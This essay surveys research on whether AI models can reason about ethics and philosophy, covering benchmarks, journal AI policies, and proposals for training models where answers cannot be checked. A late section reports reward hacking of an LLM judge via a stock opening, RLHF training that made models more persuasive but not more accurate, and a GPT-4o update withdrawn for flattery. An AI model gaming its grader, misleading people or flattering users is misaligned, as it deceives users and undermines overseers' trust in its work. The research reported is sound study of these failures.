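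*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. In the study, 900 Americans rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas from the column. They considered GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, though not clearly more nuanced.

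Both experiments measured how well members of the public thought models construct arguments. People who need an ethicist may not be able to reliably tell good moral advice from bad. Raters may also prefer fluent, polite prose. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of gloss" while "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

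Experts as well as laypeople can prefer an AI's answers to questions that call for judgment, and a study of law teaching suggests that style isn't the only reason. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 representative questions for contracts courses, then rated answers without knowing who had written them, and rated the AI's above their colleagues'. Mentat's *The expert moat, blind-tested* reports that they preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and that length, clarity and other features of style couldn't fully account for this. However, writing short answers for students is very different from doing original research, and contract law has more settled answers than ethics does.

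Another way to avoid rewarding answers for their polish is to grade particular steps of the reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) does this for 1,000 moral scenarios, using more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for what a good answer should include or avoid. If a doctor is deciding whether to tell a patient that she is dying, one criterion might be that the answer considers whether she would want time to put her affairs in order. An answer that recommends telling the truth and one that recommends lying could both score well, because the grade depends on the reasoning.

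The models met about four fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only about half of those for reasoning logically. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it did. In another 150 examples, the models had to reason within five moral theories, and they tended to do better with Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's deontology than with the others.

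These grades also have limits. Another language model applies the criteria, since there are too many answers for people to mark by hand. The model being tested can score well by mentioning every consideration on the list, even if it weighs them badly. It also gets no credit for good considerations that the experts missed.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Answering "no" to both "May the doctor lie to the patient?" and "Must the doctor refrain from lying to the patient?" is contradictory. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas however the question was phrased, and so reversed their advice when the wording changed. The 474 people in the comparison group did not. The models also had a stronger preference than people did for doing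 nothing over acting. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

If a test asks each question in only one way, a habit of answering "no" could look like a moral view. When a model answers that the doctor's lie is wrong, we should ask the question the other way round before concluding that the answer reflects an objection to lying.

### Judging arguments

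People might agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is good even though there is no agreed way to check whether utilitarianism is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on this idea, with 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the text, how strong the attack is, whether its claims are correct, and how good it is overall.

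One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from facts:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she may believe it even if she is wrong. Another critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since if all her beliefs are true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. It scored 0.95, 1 and 1. Russell's test for normative sentences also counts the second premise as normative but not the first, because changing which worlds are ideal can make Aunt Dahlia's belief about Bertie false, and therefore the second premise false, without changing what she believes.

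Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9, one of its largest mistakes. It explained that hiding an "ought" in a factual premise is "a well-known fallacy", which is true, but this premise doesn't do that. The model seems to have been misled by its familiarity with the standard objection, which the argument was written to avoid. Researchers often have a different worry about familiarity, that models do well on philosophical tests because they have read the literature.

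To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same text. If a model ranked a pair in the opposite order to the main expert, they counted the difference between the expert's two scores as its error. For instance, it would lose only 0.02 for reversing critiques that she had scored 0.45 and 0.43, but 0.95 for preferring a worthless critique to one she had scored 0.95. These are some of the average errors, over 856 pairs:

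| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

Each figure could be off by about 0.02, so the order of the top two isn't certain. But the models have clearly improved. GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than chance, while GPT-5 made less than half as much error as random scoring. Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results don't show the limit of what models can do.

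Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model could score. On a different measure that covers all the scales, Cooper and colleagues found that Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average across the 209 critiques they had both rated. The scores of GPT-5, the best model, were somewhat further from Cooper's, differing by 0.208.

In a smaller test, experts scored 52 critiques separately and then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, each expert's scores differed from the eventual average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069, and only three large disagreements remained. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169.

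Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts rather than opposing philosophical views. In one case, the experts largely agreed about how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Experts therefore seem to agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions, so having them rate arguments comes closer to checking philosophical work than having them vote on the answer. But these raters were a handful of collaborators, one of whom produced about two thirds of the ratings, and they acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more.

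A model might also score well by recognising the style of a critique, without following its argument, because the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong and those written by models are disproportionately weak.

Letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

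Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has some questions with agreed answers and some without. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential decision theorists take one box, because people who do so almost always get the $1 million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Philosophers disagree about what to do, but they agree about what each theory recommends, so answers to that second question can be marked right or wrong.

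*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests language models on questions with agreed answers and on questions that decision theorists dispute. Models that did better on the first kind also tended to favour evidential decision theory. This is at most weak evidence for the theory, since the same training may have produced both the skill and the preference.

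In the informal survey, Gemini 1.5's answer to Newcomb's problem was to take both boxes, as many philosophers would, but its argument was wrong. Its stated reason was that taking one box relies on the unlikely assumption that the past prediction affects the present outcome. In fact, the prediction does affect the outcome, since it determines whether the million is there. Causal decision theorists deny that the present choice affects the past prediction. A grader who checked only the answer would have missed that Gemini's argument had the causation backwards.

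### Originating a view worth having

It is much harder to test whether a model can have a good new idea, because specialists have to read what it writes and decide whether they have learned anything. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. The participants gave interviews every year and rated answers to philosophical questions without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They thought the machine was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning, which means developing a view by working through opposing views. They went from resisting the technology to using it as a tool, and then to doubting in principle that it could do philosophy. The sample is small, and hiding the author's identity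 only helps if the raters can't guess it from the style.

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, commented on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he had received about a dozen papers that he suspected were written by AI. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, and he identified another only after the referee's comments had come back. His count leaves out any AI-written papers that were good enough to seem human. He doubts there are many, because he thinks a paper that argues for a point throughout almost certainly has a person behind it.

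In August 2026 the journal Philosophy & Public Affairs knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein describes working with Claude much as a "heavy-handed supervisor" works with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The article is evidence that Claude can construct arguments for a given thesis under expert supervision. The editor regarded publishing it as an experiment, so its acceptance wasn't a blind test of quality.

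The AI Philosophy Competition may provide better evidence. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays that were primarily AI-generated, each with a report on how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Easwaran, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. Because the rules allow some human guidance, readers will need the reports to work out which ideas came from the AI.

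Even in mathematics, original work has to be more than correct to be worthwhile. Easwaran recounts in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* that someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI had generated about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates a difficulty for philosophers, who couldn't narrow down 1,000 machine-written papers as mathematicians can, by first discarding those whose proofs fail.

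### What philosophers want from a model

Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought models could reliably help with serious thinking. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

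The interviewees had two main complaints. The first was that the models had no views of their own. They set out every side of a question without judging between them, and when a philosopher pointed out a mistake, they apologised profusely but didn't address it. Several interviewees found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. The second complaint was that the models took no initiative. They answered questions but never asked any, so they were little use to someone who hadn't yet worked out what to ask.

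Ye and colleagues inferred that a good tool for critical thinking needs lasting views, initiative or both, and they proposed three roles a model might play. The last column gives a hypothetical example of each role for someone writing a paper on the doctor's lie.

| Role | Lasting views | Initiative | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocutor | Yes | Yes | Disagrees with her, remembers last week's discussion and raises questions of its own |
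| Monitor | No | Yes | Points out, unasked, that she has assumed the patient wants to be spared |
| Respondent | Yes | No | Reacts to her draft as a convinced Kantian would |

Some of the complaints are out of date. For example, interviewees objected that models forgot everything between sessions, and several companies have since given their chatbots a memory. But a better model wouldn't satisfy everyone, because many of the philosophers valued thinking things through for themselves. In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom quotes a philosopher who compares using AI in a paper to looking up the answer to the day's Wordle.

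The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that if AI would make a paper better, as judged by experts who don't know which version had its help, an author would be irresponsible not to use it, unless doing so had other serious drawbacks. He compares this to cancer research, where nobody would respect a researcher who did worse work because she enjoyed doing it alone. The comparison is convincing if a philosophy paper is meant to give readers true or well-supported claims, but less so if the main benefit of philosophy is the understanding people gain by doing it, since they don't gain that understanding by having AI do the work for them.

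### What the journals allow

Almost all journals agree that an AI system can't be an author. The usual reasons are that a language model can't be held accountable and can't approve the final manuscript (Loi 2025, *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*). The journal *Ethics* has adopted this rule, and its editors may ban people who break its AI policy from submitting or reviewing (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*).

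Journals and publishers agree less about how much help an author may have from AI. *New Artificial Intelligence Policy released by OLH* (Everett, 2026) explains that the Open Library of Humanities, a publisher, asks authors to declare substantial uses of generative AI in their research. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* is much stricter. Authors must confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations, and the journal may publicly retract an article if this is false. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that Philosophy & Public Affairs banned AI-authored content in the same month it published Goldstein's article.

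Authors may not follow disclosure rules. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu (2025) in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed using AI, though many more authors must have used it. Referees also break rules. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* quotes the publisher Elsevier's ban on using generative AI to review papers, and a graduate student who waited months for machine-written comments that a chatbot could have provided immediately.

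### Is human authorship evidence of quality?

Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, argued in July 2026 that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous quotes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention before they have assessed them.
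2. Human experts think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects sensitivities that they may not be aware of.
3. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it is worth reading.

Schwitzgebel says this would hold even if a model had produced exactly the same text. The arguments would be identical, but how much reason you have to believe a claim can also depend on who makes it. If a doctor and a stranger tell you in the same words that a mole on your arm is harmless, you have more reason to believe the doctor because you can't assess the mole yourself.

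He also denies that an expert can make a machine's text her own by approving it. When she writes, she has to search for the right word, but when she reads a finished draft, she can easily let an approximate one pass. He doesn't object to every use of language models in writing.

Another commenter's experience supports him. This commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would eventually make sense and be worth the effort, but didn't have that confidence in passages Claude had written and didn't know whether to keep trying to understand them.

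The claim that experts think better than models is the step most open to challenge. It is an empirical claim and may not stay true. On the evidence so far, experts seem better at judging arguments and having new ideas, but the law professors' preferences suggest that models may already match or beat them at short explanations. If models came to reason better than most philosophers, readers would have a reason to read the models' work first.

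Dan Kaufman objects to AI in philosophy in Leiter Reports (2026). He argues that philosophy is more like literature than science because it expresses its author's history, outlook and voice. On his view, human authorship is itself part of what makes a work of philosophy valuable. But someone who reads a paper to find out whether it is permissible for doctors to lie could reasonably reply that she wants the best arguments, whatever their source.

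The philosopher Dale E. Miller raised a different objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's argument. He agreed that human authorship is useful evidence of quality for an unpublished paper found on the internet, but he argued that publication in the journal Ethics is such strong evidence that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another commenter replied that published papers vary dramatically in quality even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller accepted that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he saw no clear reason to prefer a paper by a human he knew nothing about to one by an AI.

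Peer review can fail. The Prindle Institute (2026) discusses a paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics that passed review despite disputed references. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of the journal Bioethics, wrote that his journal's automated check would have screened out the paper before any referee saw it. Such a check can detect nonexistent references, but it can't assess whether an argument is sound.

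Miller's reply is strongest for people who read published articles. It doesn't help the editors and referees who produce the evidence he relies on, because they have to decide which submissions deserve hours of their time before anyone has reviewed them. They will face this decision more often because a model can write a plausible paper in minutes. Schwitzgebel's argument gives them a reason to favour work by people at that stage, at least while experts reason better than models.

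They would still have to know which submissions those are. Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter, points out that there is no public method for verifying that a person wrote a text. A journal that requires human authorship must therefore rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches, which favours people the editors already trust and makes anonymous review harder to maintain. Matthew Braham asked colleagues to tell human-written short hotel reviews from AI-written ones, and reports that they were right only 53 to 66 percent of the time. A philosophy paper is longer and gives a reader more evidence, but authors who want to hide their use of AI can revise the paper before they submit it.

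## Whether machines can become good at philosophy when answers cannot be checked

Schwitzgebel's argument for favouring human authors holds only while experts reason better than language models. Models have come a long way in mathematics, where a program can mark their attempts. Wei Dai has long worried that they won't come as far in philosophy, where no program can. His argument, pieced together from several posts, runs roughly as follows:

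- Machines improve fastest at tasks where someone can check the answers.
- Philosophers have no answer key, and no test that could replace one.
- Developers have weaker reasons to work on philosophy than on coding, mathematics and science.
- So machines will lag behind in philosophy, perhaps for a long time.

The lag would matter because science keeps raising new philosophical questions. If a machine could make a working copy of Ada's mind, for example, people would have to decide whether they may switch the copy off. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* warns of enormous waste if a powerful AI acts on wrong philosophical ideas. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems must fall dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

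### The comparison with hands

In January 2024, image generators drew most things well but often drew hands with four or six fingers. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai (2024) treated this as a warning about AI doing philosophy. Good examples of hands were scarce, because hands fill a tiny part of most pictures and are often hidden behind a cup or a sleeve. But anyone can spot a sixth finger, photographers can take more pictures of hands, and the anatomy is well understood. Dai therefore expected the problem to be solvable, and image generators have since become much better at hands.

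Training text contains little good philosophy, and developers lack the remedies they have in other fields where good examples are scarce. They can't quickly commission another ten thousand excellent papers. Nobody has an explicit account of how good philosophers reason, and people find it hard to tell whether a model's philosophy is improving.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence so far partly supports the premise about checking. In Cooper and colleagues' tests and in MoReBench, skill at checkable tasks seemed to carry over poorly to philosophy, but newer models judged critiques much better than older ones. Models do get better at some philosophical tasks without an exact check, so the premise supports expecting slower progress in philosophy rather than no progress.

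Philosophy also has an advantage over most sciences in that it needs no physical experiments, as Matthew Adelstein points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* (written under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought). A model that studies cells has to wait for them to grow, but a model can work on Newcomb's problem without interruption. This makes it quick to produce arguments, but it doesn't make it quick to find out which of them are good.

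Someone who agrees with Timothy Williamson that philosophy is one science among others might deny that there will be a lag. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if philosophers and scientists use much the same methods, a machine that can do science can do philosophy. And if philosophy advances by small contributions from thousands of people, thousands of copies of a model could each work on a small part. The post nevertheless considers Dai more likely to be right. One reason to agree is that developers can use a model's failed predictions in chemistry to improve it, but would seldom get such feedback on its philosophy.

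The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a different doubt in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Shah thought Dai had to show that AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have grown anyway. He suspected that the gap might even shrink. Animals can't do philosophy at all and people are only just capable of it, so philosophy may have more room for improvement than technology. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

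But the gap can grow even if AI helps both fields equally. Suppose, for illustration, that new technology raises 20 philosophical questions in a decade and philosophers settle 5 of them, leaving 15 open. If AI makes both processes ten times as fast, technology raises 200 questions and philosophers settle 50, leaving 150. To keep the number of open questions at 15, AI would have to make philosophy 37 times as fast. So someone could accept Shah's point about room for improvement and still share Dai's worry.

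Dai added that working out how philosophy works is itself a philosophical problem, so machines that are bad at philosophy won't be much help with it. Shah saw no reason to believe this if the problem is merely neglected, since people could ask the machines to work on it later.

Philosophy's biggest questions have no answer key, but philosophers have eliminated some answers. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, which says that a claim has meaning only if it is true by definition or testable by observation. That claim is itself neither, so it is meaningless by its own standard. Few philosophers now accept it. David Chalmers likewise said in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that there is obviously some progress and that the better question is why there isn't more.

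Thane Ruthenis thinks the missing piece is a good definition of philosophy. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* describes philosophical reasoning as the search for concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. They had to give it positive mass to explain why some materials lost weight when burned and negative mass to explain why metals gained it. Explanations based on atoms and molecules worked better because the same few concepts applied in every case. A developer could reward a model for finding concepts that are simple, accurate and still useful on new examples.

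This would be a real check, and Ruthenis expects advanced AI to be philosophical. But it suits questions that are becoming scientific better than moral ones, because "wrong" may be an excellent concept even if it doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

In the comments on Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a commenter who was building a company argued that philosophers can get feedback from the world too. He thought good philosophy should make people more capable, so philosophers should test their ideas by founding institutions, raising money and persuading others. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The commenter answered that it had taught him a lot about why people act as they do, and about his own values. That is plausible, but success shows only what works, not what is right. A founder who gets rich after misleading her investors has learned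 something about investors, but not whether she was entitled to mislead them.

As for incentives, Dai wrote in 2024 that more people were visibly trying to fix how AI generates images of hands than how it does philosophy. In 2023 he had described four acquaintances' attitudes to the problem. One expected to leave philosophy to digital copies of human minds, and another thought the problem would be easy but was too busy to publish the solution. A third kept it in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better suited to something else. A reader of the 2024 post listed other obstacles, including that there was no research agenda with manageable parts and no training programme for newcomers.

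More people now work on making machines good at philosophy. Ruthenis's essay won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, and Cooper and colleagues have built their benchmark. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that philosophers have some obligation to help build it. The commercial incentive is still weaker than in coding, where customers notice when a program doesn't run. People want advice on moral questions, but they may keep paying for advice they like whether or not it is good. If unanswered philosophical questions began to delay profitable work, companies would have a stronger reason to answer them correctly.

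### Letting each generation grade the next

Most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. A student may see that Derek Parfit's arguments are very good without being able to produce anything like them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that developers could build on this ability step by step:

1. Human philosophers grade a model's philosophical work, and the developers train it to earn better grades.
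2. If the philosophers can recognise work somewhat better than their own, the model eventually becomes somewhat better than they are.
3. That model grades the next one, which it can likewise raise above its own level.
4. The developers repeat this for as long as it works.

The graders would mark how well a model reasons, not whether they agree with its conclusions, because otherwise a utilitarian philosopher's grades would train the model to be utilitarian.

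The plan needs graders to keep recognising work better than their own, however good they become. Suppose the best human philosophers score 100 on a scale of philosophical skill and can recognise work up to 110. If every later grader can also recognise work 10 points above its own level, the models reach 200 after ten rounds. But if that margin halves each round, they reach 110, then 115, then 117.5, and never pass 120. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the margin might disappear but would find that a bit surprising, because in many other fields people can recognise better work than they can produce. His interviewer at Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

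Small errors could also accumulate. If the human philosophers slightly overrate confident prose, the first model will learn to write it, and may then favour it when grading the next model. This bias may never be discovered, because philosophy has no equivalent of the lost games that reveal a chess program's bad habits.

Grading also covers only part of what philosophers do. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past ideas. Someone who has learned the stopped clock example, for instance, starts looking for lucky coincidences in other definitions of knowledge. Dai thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments, and developers could then search for the arguments it scores highest. But there are few records of how philosophers come up with ideas, and none of the changes in their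 heads. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving these parts out would do no harm.

A model's grades may also depend on which humans do the grading. A commenter on Dai's post about hands said that a follower of Jacques Derrida and an analytic philosopher, who is trained to value explicit argument, may each regard the other's work as too bad to count as philosophy. One might grade a model as superb when the other finds it worthless. Dai hopes that a better understanding of both traditions would help, but if it doesn't come in time, he expects AI developers to follow their own taste.

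Even graders from the same tradition might find that skill doesn't lead to one answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. But he also says that anyone who becomes good enough at biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that something similar may hold in ethics. Biologists, however, also have fossils and DNA, which would have counted against the theory if it were false.

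### What happens when a model does the marking

Developers already train models on tasks that have no exact check, often by having another language model mark the answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave the marking model a checklist for each question, mainly in medicine and science. For a question about chest pain, the checklist might include whether the answer mentions when to call an ambulance. Training on these marks worked better than training on a single overall mark. A checklist for a philosophy essay could likewise include whether the essay answers the strongest objection, but someone would have to decide which objection that is.

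Language models used as judges can also be fooled. Yulai Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), describe a training run that collapsed because the model ended up writing only a stock opening that promised a solution. The judge kept marking these empty replies as correct, even though it had the right answers to compare them with.

People make similar mistakes when they judge answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a common method, rewarding answers that people prefer. On difficult reading questions, the training made the models more convincing but not more accurate, and people with limited time accepted wrong answers more often. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on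 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said that this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Zhao's and Wen's groups could detect the problem because the questions had right answers. If a model learned to write essays on free will that philosophers found very convincing, nobody could tell how many of its conclusions were false. Dai fears this kind of apparent progress. In 2024 he thought almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy, because AI was so obviously bad at it. If models seemed to improve more than they had, many people might start to trust them, and it could be hard to persuade those people to stop.

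One of his suggestions is to train a copy of a model purely to persuade, then subtract the resulting changes in the numbers inside it from the original model. The result might rely less on persuasive tricks. But good arguments are also persuasive, so the subtraction might also remove some of the model's ability to argue well.

### Trusting whatever works elsewhere

Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, has proposed a plan that doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. According to Bentham’s Bulldog, who considers it arguably the most promising plan, it would go like this:

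1. Developers train several highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories.
2. They test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the systems that did best, and trust the answers.

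People often reason like this about one another. If a mechanic has been right about every fault you could check, you have some reason to believe her about one you can't. Forecasting is an especially useful test because it rewards judgement as well as calculation, and developers can choose questions that will be answered within months.

The mechanic's record is good evidence about the hidden fault because that fault is the same kind as the ones you checked. Shulman's plan likewise requires ethics to be the same kind of thing as physics. But simplicity may be a better guide to the laws of nature than to what people owe one another. If so, the tests would select a system that favors simple moral theories too strongly.

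A more basic problem is that two systems could do equally well on every test and still give different answers about ethics. Both might predict exactly how a pig in pain will behave, while only one counts the pain as a reason against causing it. No experiment or forecast could distinguish them, because their predictions are the same. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but replies that training might produce good ones, because a highly capable system wouldn't share common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem too big to picture.

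That reply works for some mistakes. People who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 usually agree, once they notice, that they have made a mistake, because they already think that more birds matter more. Removing a bias brings a person's judgements into line with values she already has, but in the pig case one of the systems lacks the relevant value. Shulman's plan therefore seems more promising for questions about time or free will than for questions about what ultimately matters.

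### Philosophy as a by-product of intelligence

Developers may not need a special plan to make machines good at philosophy. Evolution selected for reasoning that helped people survive and reproduce, not for right answers to puzzles like Newcomb's problem, yet people turned out to be able to do philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the same might happen with machines, especially since developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to make them think clearly about important subjects.

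This argument assumes that people have philosophical knowledge in the first place. Bentham's Bulldog defends the assumption by listing things we know but can't check, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with fake memories and fossils in place, and that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. If people can know such things, they must have some way of knowing them, and a machine could presumably imitate it.

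Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers to the objection that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. First, he thinks people can also know about matters that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as whether God exists. Second, if moral truths did depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, a machine could investigate what people would value as a question of fact. Third, the theory that moral truths depend on attitudes is itself a philosophical claim that nobody can check, so someone who claims to know it already accepts that people can know such claims.

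However, nearly everybody agrees on his best examples. He also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, but able philosophers reject his answer. Evolution is also doubtful support for his argument. It gave people a strong tendency to favour their own children and their own group, which helped them to reproduce whether or not it was morally justified. If some of our moral intuitions exist only because they were useful, humans may be intelligent without having reliable moral knowledge.

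Bentham's Bulldog isn't sure whether general intelligence would be enough, because reasoning might make a system's beliefs consistent without making them true. He thinks there is perhaps a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He is more confident that AI would at least get closer to those answers than people do.

### When agreement is evidence

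All these plans become more convincing if different systems reach the same answer. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training many models, or using several plans at once, and trusting the results where they agree. Systems that err independently would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, and each system has a 70 percent chance of being right. The table shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. In the middle column, there is a 50 percent chance that all the systems took their answer from one shared source, which is also right 70 percent of the time.

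| Systems that all agree | Fully independent | Even chance of a shared source | Certainly a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 71% | 70% |

In the middle column, agreement among ten systems is less convincing than agreement among three, because ten independent systems would rarely all agree. When ten systems do agree, they most likely share a source.

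Today's language models are far from independent of one another. Companies train them on much the same books and websites, and some of that text now comes from other models. When four models in the informal survey all favoured moral realism, they may have been repeating a majority view they had all learned from philosophers. Shared habits among human graders could also produce agreement.

The table also assumes that each system is right more often than not. If each had only a 40 percent chance of being right, agreement between independent systems would be evidence against their answer. Nobody can measure that chance in philosophy, although success on checkable questions, as in Shulman's plan, might help estimate it.

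A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning withheld from the training data. Withholding that reasoning would make agreement more informative. For instance, developers could check whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 comes up with a counterexample like the stopped clock. Dai replied that the models could still share an error that nobody had thought to test for, and that they might fail on whole classes of problems that people haven't yet discovered.

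Ruthenis gives a reason to expect some agreement that doesn't come from copying. He relies on the hypothesis that the structure of the world leads any efficient learner to roughly the same concepts, whatever its goals. For example, trees have so much in common that a system without the concept of a tree would waste effort describing each one from scratch. He says studies of neural networks support the basic idea. But systems that share concepts can still disagree about what to do, such as whether to cut down a tree.

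### Carlsmith: learning to extend concepts as people do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, doubts that all philosophical questions have answers on which every intelligent being would converge. He sees much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, people know roughly what counts as manipulation because they have met flatterers and swindlers. But they have never dealt with an adviser that could predict how every possible sentence would change their minds, and it is unclear when such an adviser would be manipulating them rather than just choosing its words well.

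Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept to this case. People could still care a great deal about how a machine extends it, because they want the machine to do so in the way they would endorse after reflection. That way may be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology. He contrasts this with safety engineering, where different alien species would plausibly arrive at similar methods, since bad methods make bad predictions. If he is right, a machine would learn ethics more as people absorb a culture than as they learn physics.

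An advanced system might be able to work out how people would extend the concept of manipulation, but Carlsmith thinks it is harder to ensure that the system reasons that way when it acts. He doesn't demand perfection, because two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly in the situations that matter, and some borderline questions, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, matter very little.

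On this view, the lag argument would mean that machines could reason in ways people would reject, since there would be no independent truth for them to fall behind in finding. Developers could check machines' answers at least partly against human practice. They have plenty of evidence about that practice, but much less about what people would endorse in cases people have never encountered.

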